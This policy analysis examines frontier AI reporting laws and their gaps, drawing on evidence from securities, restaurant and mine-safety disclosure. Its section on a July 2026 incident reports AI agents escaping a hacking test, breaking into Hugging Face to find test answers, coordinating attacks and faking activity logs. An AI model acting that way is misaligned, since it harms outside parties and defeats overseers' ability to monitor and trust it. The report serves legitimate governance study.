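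Some risks aren't tied to any particular model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage the company's security, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety committee. A reporting duty that applies to the company rather than to each model can cover all of these. It can also require reports at regular intervals, which avoids arguments about whether an updated model is a new one.

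Banking law works in roughly this way, because a bank's safety depends on what it does every day. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time, because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect, particularly when a company keeps changing a model that millions of people use.

A company could try to avoid the mandate by splitting its spending between subsidiaries so that none exceeds $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be easy to notice. Their reply is persuasive for American companies, but an American official would find it much harder to check a private Chinese company's accounts.

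The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they don't have a very good answer. Under their proposal, officials would still know more about the companies most likely to discover a new danger first.

SB 53 already partly takes this approach. The law applies only to companies that train a large model, but many of its duties concern the company's own conduct, including its security and how it treats employees who raise concerns. Legislators could keep those duties and add research spending as an alternative to the revenue test, which would extend the law to well-funded companies that don't sell anything.

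### Models used only inside the company

Most duties to publish begin when a developer releases a model, by which time its staff may have been using it for months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Models used internally may lack the usual safeguards and may have access to the company's code and training systems.

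California and New York count a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so no model report is due before then. Until that point, officials rely on a large developer's safety framework, any incident reports, and the internal-use summaries, which cover whatever risk assessments the company has made.

The usual three-month schedule for those summaries can be slow. Suppose a developer sent California a summary on 20 February, and the developer's staff began using a much more capable model on 24 February. The next summary would be due on 20 May. If the developer announced the model on 7 April, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, officials could learn about it from the news six weeks before the summary arrived.

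*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies further gaps. Frameworks must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines that word. A developer might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools, making it far more capable by March. The developer decides whether those changes matter.

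The EU's code of practice requires a detailed model report only when a company puts a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that if a model is purely internal, officials mainly get the company's general safety framework. They argue that many internal models legally count as on the market because the developer has built them into a system for its own use, but no court has tested this argument.

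More specific questions would improve the summaries. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report separately on models that misbehave and on employees who misuse models, with evidence of the means, motive and opportunity for each. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests asking companies how long their models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Officials could compare those figures from one quarter to the next.

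### Foreign developers and downloadable models

These laws can apply to developers based abroad. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, and a company based elsewhere must usually appoint a representative in the EU. New York's law requires only some connection between the model and the state. California's law doesn't mention a connection to the state, but a Chinese company that offered a large enough model to Californians would apparently have to file the same reports as OpenAI.

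Enforcement is harder against a company with no staff or money in the United States, because a state can win a penalty and never collect it. The EU can also order a model off its market, which works well enough for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers.

A reporting mandate works badly once people can download a model's weights. Publishing the weights counts as deployment in California, so a covered developer would have to provide a model report. In Europe, developers of open models with systemic risk keep all their safety duties. But a developer can't see what people do with their own copies, so it will discover few of the incidents it must report. An order to withdraw the model wouldn't delete those copies.

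Most people who run copies of a model have no duty to report its risks. A cloud company that hosts somebody else's model usually has none because it didn't train the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Legislators could require large hosting companies to report incidents. California's failed SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, though CSIS notes that its successors dropped them.

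### Rules in South Korea, China, Britain and the G7

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the American and European laws. An operator whose system took at least 10^26 operations to train and meets further conditions must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

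China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The assessments deal mainly with political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, including those it uses only internally. Since November 2025 China has also required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. This requirement could cover the theft of model weights, but not a test showing that a model can help make a weapon.

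Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The institute can learn more from a test than an official could from a summary, but no statute compels developers to take part.

The G7 reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025, is also voluntary. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers.

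| | Mandatory? | Does it concern severe risk? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes, as part of a general duty to manage risks to life, safety and basic rights |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Mostly no |
| UK testing agreements | No | Yes |
| G7 reporting framework | No | Partly, alongside subjects such as watermarking and research |

### Whether reporting laws help foreign rivals

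A reporting duty has a small direct cost, though opponents of regulation often argue that domestic rules slow American developers while Chinese developers catch up. The Commerce Department expected its proposed quarterly reports to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would have cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour.

The state and European duties require more work. If a developer needed 50 extra staff to meet them, at $500,000 each, the $25 million cost would be 5 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that California treats as large, but only 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. This difference is a reason to exempt small developers from the longest reports, but the cost is hardly enough to determine which of the largest gets ahead.

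Computing power matters much more. Epoch AI describes many Chinese developers as short of it compared with frontier companies, which makes it harder for them to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. A reporting law doesn't close that gap. Efficient methods can make up for some of it, as DeepSeek has shown, so a report that revealed an American developer's methods could do real damage. To prevent this, the laws let companies redact trade secrets.

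Chinese developers have duties at home too, and some need approval before they launch a service. If they sell large enough models in Europe or the United States, they also come under the reporting laws there. Developers that must report are most plausibly at a competitive disadvantage in other markets. A bank in Brazil might read an American developer's alarming report and choose a Chinese model whose developer had published nothing, although it might also trust the American developer more for disclosing the risks.

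The argument is much stronger against laws that delay releases than against laws that only require reports. If a rival is six months behind, a three-month wait for approval halves the lead. A report due on the day of release causes no delay unless the developer still has to run the tests it describes.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government could tell the Chinese government that nobody had ordered the break-in and share technical details that would help the hospital shut the agents out.

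But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and a channel between governments doesn't require any company to tell it about risks or let either government check what the other leaves out. The public would learn nothing from a confidential message, so it wouldn't help a developer that publishes its risks while a foreign rival stays silent. The other government may also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

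## What triggers a report, and how missing or false reports are caught

A government can warn another country about an escaped AI agent only if the developer has told somebody about it. Whether the developer must do so depends on how each law defines an incident. An event in July 2026 tested those definitions, and no law then in force clearly required a report.

### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. They had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents took more than 17,000 actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected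 the intrusion to its own testing.

A report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, gave more details in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a place to leave each other messages and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

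The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, with mass casualties or huge property damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

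The first three clearly don't apply to the July incident, because each requires serious harm. The fourth is disputed.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the reporting conditions one by one in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In July, they weren't sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might only have used every means available to finish the task, and the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they had done. The faked logs, which came to light later, make deception much easier to argue.

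The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reads the law as excluding this kind of test.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because an incident with no injuries and small losses falls far short of mass harm. However, the condition concerns what the incident shows about future risk. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists among the routes to catastrophe.

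Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before the report about the faked logs came out, and his opinion doesn't bind the attorney general or a court. The law arguably required a report, but a company that didn't file one would have a good defence.

New York's RAISE Act could not have required a report in July 2026, because it takes effect in 2027. New York and Illinois use California's definition, so the same dispute could arise there. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer could try to gain time by putting off its conclusion that one occurred. New York leaves less room for delay. In the State Senate's published text, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns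 enough to reasonably believe that one has.

In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether the testing exemption applied, but OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway.

US securities rules didn't apply because OpenAI isn't a listed company. If it were, it couldn't have argued that the incident happened only on someone else's systems, because the agents moved through its own research network on their way out. But it would have had to file only if the incident was important to investors. Merken and Scarcella add that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. That duty could have applied to Hugging Face if the agents had taken such data, but whether they had was still unclear in July.

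Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that isn't law, provides the clearest case for a report. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities within seven days, and the ability of agents to escape a test and hack another company would very probably count as one.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Was a report due in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days | Disputed |
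| New York and Illinois laws | The same | 72 hours | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", including serious harm to property | Without undue delay | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
| US securities rule | A cybersecurity incident material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Not from OpenAI, and uncertain for a listed developer |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | A dangerous capability | Seven days | Very probably, if it had been law |
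| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Any loss of control, among other events | 72 hours | Probably, if it had been law |

Even if SB 53 had applied, California would have learned little, because OpenAI's public statement already covered most of the information requested on the state's short form. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge how worrying the incident was, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar. None of the three state laws requires developers to include this information in an incident report.

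### Where to set the trigger

The fourth definition is somewhat circular. A developer must decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether to report, but officials want the report partly to help them decide the same things.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. They would ask for very little in most reports and much more only after the worst events. In an emergency, the company could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem.

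The number of incidents known so far is manageable, despite the concern that officials would receive many trivial reports. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A small office could read 80 short notices in a few days. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is sensible.

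A lower threshold might make developers with good monitoring look more dangerous than those with poor monitoring, because they would notice more escapes and file more reports. More staff wouldn't solve this problem. Officials should therefore avoid ranking companies by their number of reported incidents, at least until they know how well each company looks for incidents.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now also wants California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A cynical explanation is that OpenAI had already suffered the embarrassment of disclosure and may have wanted its rivals to share it. Even that motive would be a reason to support a rule that covers everyone, as a company in an assurance game would.

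### How outsiders notice that a report is missing

It is much easier to notice that a company hasn't published something than that it hasn't filed something in confidence.

The watchdog group Midas Project has twice compared OpenAI's promises with what it did and accused the company of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, was that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk but didn't appear to have added the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. The second, which Forlini (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, was that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but hadn't done so for its Astra models. These are allegations, not court findings, but nobody could have made them without a published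 framework.

Outsiders, including customers, can't check incident reports or internal-use summaries in this way. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who oversees the law as chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

An unreported incident usually becomes known because it affected somebody outside the company. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, independent researchers wrote about RubyGems, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the German website. An agent that escapes its test environment but never leaves the developer's network has no outside victim, so the public may never hear of it. KQED similarly points out that if a developer had announced no escapes by late July, that didn't mean none had occurred.

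Victims could do more if officials had to read their reports as well as developers' reports. California could require its office to review any report in which an organisation says an AI agent has attacked it, and then to ask the developers whether the agent was theirs.

### What employees can report

Employees are the most likely source of information about an incident with no outside victim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes employee tips as one of the few ways to enforce SB 53.

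The narrow definition of an incident also weakens whistleblower protection. If the July hack wasn't reportable, OpenAI didn't break the Act by not reporting it to California. To be protected, an employee who told the attorney general about a similar hack would therefore have to show a reasonable belief that the company posed a specific and substantial danger. Under a broader definition, the employee could instead say that the company failed to file a required report.

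The protection also depends on a person's job. An engineer who runs safety tests would probably qualify, but someone in sales who overhears a conversation about a cover-up probably wouldn't. Outside evaluators aren't employees, and their contracts may limit what they can publish. Legislators could extend the protection to everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, without adding a new reporting duty.

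Tips are an unreliable way to enforce a law because they depend on employees being willing to risk their careers. But an employee can tell officials exactly which document to ask for, so they don't have to ask for everything based on a general suspicion.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outsiders can check a developer's claims in several ways. Evaluators test a model, auditors compare the company's conduct with its obligations, and investigators work out what happened in an accident. After the July incident, OpenAI voluntarily brought in investigators. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to establish what its agents had done, and with METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of the models' behaviour.

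METR and Redwood's investigation produced the evidence about the faked logs, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned much less about the company than about the agents. A law could let the investigator choose which dates and questions to cover, and let the company object only to publishing particular secrets.

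An audit can also find incidents that a company never reported. Suppose a developer's internal log contains 80 incidents, and it should have reported four more of them than it did. An auditor who reads 20 entries at random will find at least one of the four with this probability:

1 − (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ÷ (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 0.69

One fairly light inspection would therefore have a 69 per cent chance of catching the company. If the auditor read 40 entries, the chance would rise to about 94 per cent.

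That only works if the company keeps a complete log and the auditor is allowed to read it. SB 53 doesn't expressly require such a log, and Illinois's audits don't cover incident reporting. Requiring a log and including it in the yearly audit would be one of the easiest improvements any of the three states could make.

### Records and the officials who read them

Proving that a report was false usually requires a record of what the company knew at the time. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of documents they redact before publishing, so a court could compare a system card with the original. But the duty doesn't extend beyond the redacted information to test logs, messages between engineers or drafts of an incident report, which would be more useful after an accident.

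Under both California's and New York's laws, a developer that learns more after filing an incident report also "may" amend it, but doesn't have to. Suppose a developer honestly reports on day 15 that its agents reached one outside company, then finds out on day 40 that they reached six. The incident section wouldn't require it to tell the state about the other five unless they were reportable incidents themselves. The EU's code, by contrast, requires regular updates.

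To be useful, reports must also go to officials who can understand them. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs to be able to keep information secure, have technical competence, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent. They don't expect any one body to be the right recipient for every report, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields.

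California divides the expertise and authority needed to handle reports among its agencies. Developers file through the state's cybersecurity centre, according to the Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre's staff should be able to understand a hacking incident, but a finding about pathogens would need different experts. An official who suspected that a report was missing or false would also have to persuade the attorney general to act.

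### What the fines are worth to a rich company

A developer has a financial reason to report an incident only if the expected penalty for hiding it exceeds the gain. The fines in state law are tiny for the richest developers.

In its securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about eight minutes.

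| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| New York's original law, later violation | $30 million | 4 hours |
| FRONTIER Act bill, incident hidden for a year | $365 million | 2 days |
| EU, 3 per cent of a year's turnover at this rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

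New York's legislature originally set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment cut these to the current amounts, bringing them closer to California's.

Suppose a frank report of an incident would cost a company like Anthropic $68 million in lost sales, or one-thousandth of a year's revenue. Neither California's fine for a single violation nor New York's original $30 million fine would deter it from hiding the incident, even if officials were certain to find out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that expected to hide the incident for a year would do better to report it if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 19 per cent. With a $2 billion fine, that threshold would be about 3 per cent.

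The European figure makes the law look stronger than it is, because the cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. At that rate for all of 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, which the company now earns in less than a day. Officials would need a 40 per cent chance of catching the company under that cap. A percentage of turnover is still a much better basis than a fixed sum, but legislators who want to deter fast-growing companies should base the cap on the most recent four quarters.

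These are also maximums, and a first offender would probably pay less. New York's penalties depend on how severe the violation was, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. But penalties can add up across violations. A company that hid 80 reportable incidents could owe California $80 million and New York $238 million ($1 million for the first incident and $3 million for each of the other 79).

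A fixed fine is hardest on smaller companies, which can least afford it, and has little effect on those with the most advanced models. The smallest developer that California counts as large, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes about 18 hours to earn $1 million.

### Whether reputation and lawsuits fill the gap

Companies fear bad publicity much more than a $1 million fine. If news of a cover-up took 1 per cent off the value of a developer worth $1 trillion, shareholders would lose $10 billion.

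But reputation also punishes the company that reports honestly. Let L be what a developer loses by reporting an incident, M what it loses if somebody else reveals that it hid one, F the fine, and p the chance that somebody does reveal it. The developer does better by reporting only if

p(M + F) > L

If the fine is very small and the chance of exposure is one in four, a company is better off reporting an incident only if exposure would hurt it more than four times as much as an honest report. That may well be true when the incident is minor and the cover-up is a scandal. It is less likely when the incident is shocking, because most of the damage to the company's reputation then comes from the news itself, whoever breaks it.

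Reputation therefore gives companies a good reason to report incidents that outsiders will probably discover. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have kept quiet for long after Hugging Face announced the attack. Reputation gives a developer much less reason to report an escape that only its own staff know about.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a company can disclose an incident and still be sued. On 4 August, several state attorneys general criticised OpenAI in a letter for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November.

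*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI may have published a lot about one incident and very little about the other 80.

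The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is a reporting law. According to Smalley, the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is 400 times as much. The court could also order OpenAI to change its conduct and return money to people who lost it. During the case, the state can ask the court to make the company produce documents, which may be more useful than any of the penalties.

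Litigation is slow, though. Bonta sued four months after the incident, and a trial could be years away. Private plaintiffs must also have suffered harm before they can sue. The RAISE Act doesn't give individuals a right to sue over a missing report, though it leaves their other legal rights unchanged. Lawsuits can punish a company after a disaster, but governments want incident reports mainly to prevent one.

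### The case for protecting companies that report

A government can encourage reporting by increasing what a developer loses by staying silent, or by reducing L, what it loses by reporting honestly. A safe harbour reduces the legal part of L.

Suppose a developer would lose 40 units by filing a frank report, 15 of them from the risk that a plaintiff will use the report in court. If it would lose 100 in total by hiding the incident and getting caught, it reports when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent. A safe harbour that removed the legal risk would cut the loss from reporting to 25. The developer would then report once that chance passed 25 per cent, so officials would receive more reports without investigating more.

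Confidentiality lowers another part of L, because customers and rivals don't see the report. Kolt and colleagues propose tiered disclosure. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as plans for future training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, including near misses, which many public databases leave out.

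Under their principle of reciprocity, a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. In the two-developer game, this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Without reciprocity, if B publishes, A scores 6 by publishing and 7 by staying silent. If B's safety information is worth 2 to A, and A can see it only by contributing, A scores 8 by publishing instead of 6. If B contributes nothing, A has nothing to gain from reciprocity and still does better by staying silent. Each developer would therefore report if it expected the other to, so a fairly small fine might be enough to get both to report.

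However, a company well ahead of its rivals might not value their safety information. Reciprocity would then give that company less reason to report than other developers have, even though its reports matter most.

### The case against secrecy and immunity

The main objection is that these protections can shield the conduct that reporting should expose. California alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. If a law gave immunity for any incident reported on time, OpenAI could have ended the case by filing a short form. A company could also take more risks in its tests, knowing that a prompt report would protect it.

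A narrower safe harbour avoids most of this problem. It would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. A company would lose the protection if its report was late or knowingly false. Plaintiffs would find it harder to prove their cases than they do now, but some would never have learned of the incident without the report.

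Another weakness of tiered disclosure is that none of the tiers includes the public. Kolt and colleagues were close to the industry, since three of the ten did the work at Google DeepMind, and they say much more about protecting sensitive information than about what voters should know. People living near a chemical plant would not be satisfied if its owner discussed leaks only with other chemical companies.

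Secrecy also excludes useful critics. Arnold and Llerena observe that some of the best questions about the July incident came from academics, amateurs and employees of rival companies, who could ask them only because OpenAI had published an account. They accept that a report can reveal intellectual property or help an attacker, and they suggest that companies could anonymise and combine some reports. But there are so few frontier developers that a knowledgeable reader could often guess which company an anonymous report described.

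The strongest reasons for secrecy are temporary. Publishing a software flaw is dangerous until the software's owner has fixed it, and investigators may blame the wrong cause before they finish. A law could keep the first report confidential and require a public version after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. Officials could extend that period only if they agreed that the danger remained. The company would still be somewhat embarrassed, but it would have time to fix the problem first.

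### Whether to learn from accidents or punish them

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines nine American industries with established reporting systems and identifies seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. SB 53 shows how each choice works in practice.

| Design choice | Options | What California chose |
|---|---|---|
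| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability | Some of both |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, victims or the public; various public or private bodies | Developers must report and the public may; the Office of Emergency Services receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
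| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing with other officials, and an anonymised yearly summary |

In a safety incident an AI system harms outsiders, while in a security incident outsiders harm the system, for example by stealing its weights. A hazard is a flaw in a system, and it becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The July incident harmed Hugging Face and was arguably a near miss for something much worse. It was so hard to classify because SB 53 covers near misses only through its fourth definition.

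Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most other design choices. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely achieve both, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People describe their mistakes more freely to someone who can't punish them, but a body without that power can't hold a company to account. Wei and Heim therefore propose separate systems. A law could require frontier AI developers to report actual harm and the most serious escapes to a regulator that can impose penalties. Developers could voluntarily report smaller near misses to a body with no power over them, as American pilots do to NASA.

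Wei and Heim give another reason to involve a body that isn't a regulator. Regulators may not want to receive many incident reports if they think the reports will make them look bad. For example, an agency that has just told the public that its rules are working has little reason to invite reports of their failures.

They also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of sources when knowledge of incidents is spread widely. In the United States, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all report harm from pesticides, because no one group sees all of it. AI agents that work across the internet could harm people in just as many places. But at present the developer usually has the logs, so reports from victims would add to the developer's duty to report and couldn't replace it.

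In all three states, a report can reach an office that can punish the company. Illinois's attorney general gets incident reports from the start, New York's AI office must consider sending them to its attorney general, and California's emergency office may share them with other state agencies. A developer deciding whether to voluntarily report a near miss in any of these states would have to assume that a prosecutor might read the report.

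## What reporting mandates have achieved in other industries

No frontier AI law has been in force long enough for anyone to measure whether it prevents harm. Other industries have had reporting duties for decades. Economists have compared firms that had to report with similar firms that didn't, and found that a duty to report can make companies behave better. But companies can also improve their reported figures without making anyone safer, and the most famous success credited to a reporting duty, a fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles, probably had another cause.

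### What the 1964 securities law was worth to investors

American companies listed on a stock exchange have had to publish regular financial reports since 1934. In 1964, Congress extended this requirement to large companies whose shares traded through dealers, or "over the counter". Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, used the change to estimate how much investors valued the reports. They compared the newly covered companies with similar ones on the exchanges, which already had to report.

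Shares of the most affected companies returned about 3.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the bill's proposal until it took effect, they returned between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than expected. The 3.5 per cent figure is more reliable, because something else could have raised the price of over-the-counter shares over the longer period.

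The study measured share prices, so it can't show whether the reports helped anyone except shareholders. Some of the shareholders' gain may have come at the expense of company insiders, who could no longer take advantage of shareholders so easily. But the study is good evidence that a mandate can help readers who can act on the information. Investors could compare companies' profits and sell their shares if they disliked what they saw.

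### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their latest hygiene inspection result in the window as a letter grade. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which helped the researchers separate its effect from other changes.

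Restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by an estimated 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 per cent more than it would have with a B. Where the cards were introduced, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants could choose whether to display their card, and hygiene improved almost as much. A standard card may therefore be enough to start the unraveling that economic theory predicts, because customers can see which restaurants don't display one. But as Jin and Leslie point out, the restaurants may have expected their city to require display, and most cities did so within a year.

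*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that people cited the finding about hospital admissions in 61 per cent of the debates it identified on whether to adopt restaurant grades. The paper also shows that the finding was probably wrong. A huge salmonella outbreak, mostly from contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California a few years before the grades were introduced. Infections then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which never graded its restaurants.

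| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" of about the same size there.

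Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that the fall in infections in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accept that it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That might explain part of the pattern, but not why infections in Los Angeles had already fallen by a fifth before the county issued any grades, or why they fell twice as fast in Orange County in 1998.

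The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But the rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to argue that the kitchens really were cleaner. Inspectors might instead have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. *Fudging the Nudge*, by Daniel Ho, covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies among inspectors in New York.

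Customers seem to respond to hygiene scores when they see them while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting the scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12 per cent for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

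### Mine-safety records in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. That July, Congress required companies that file with the securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up those records on a government website, so the law only added another place to find them.

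*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't file with the regulator. Safety citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by about 13 per cent relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the companies slowed down a little to work more safely. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings also responded to the disclosures, so investors had apparently paid little attention to the records before then.

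The timing weakens this result. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, and after the disaster inspectors and journalists may have watched other listed companies more closely than private ones. If so, some of the improvement would have come without the new law. The result is still more convincing than the one on restaurants, because government inspectors issue the citations and the injury figures moved in the same direction.

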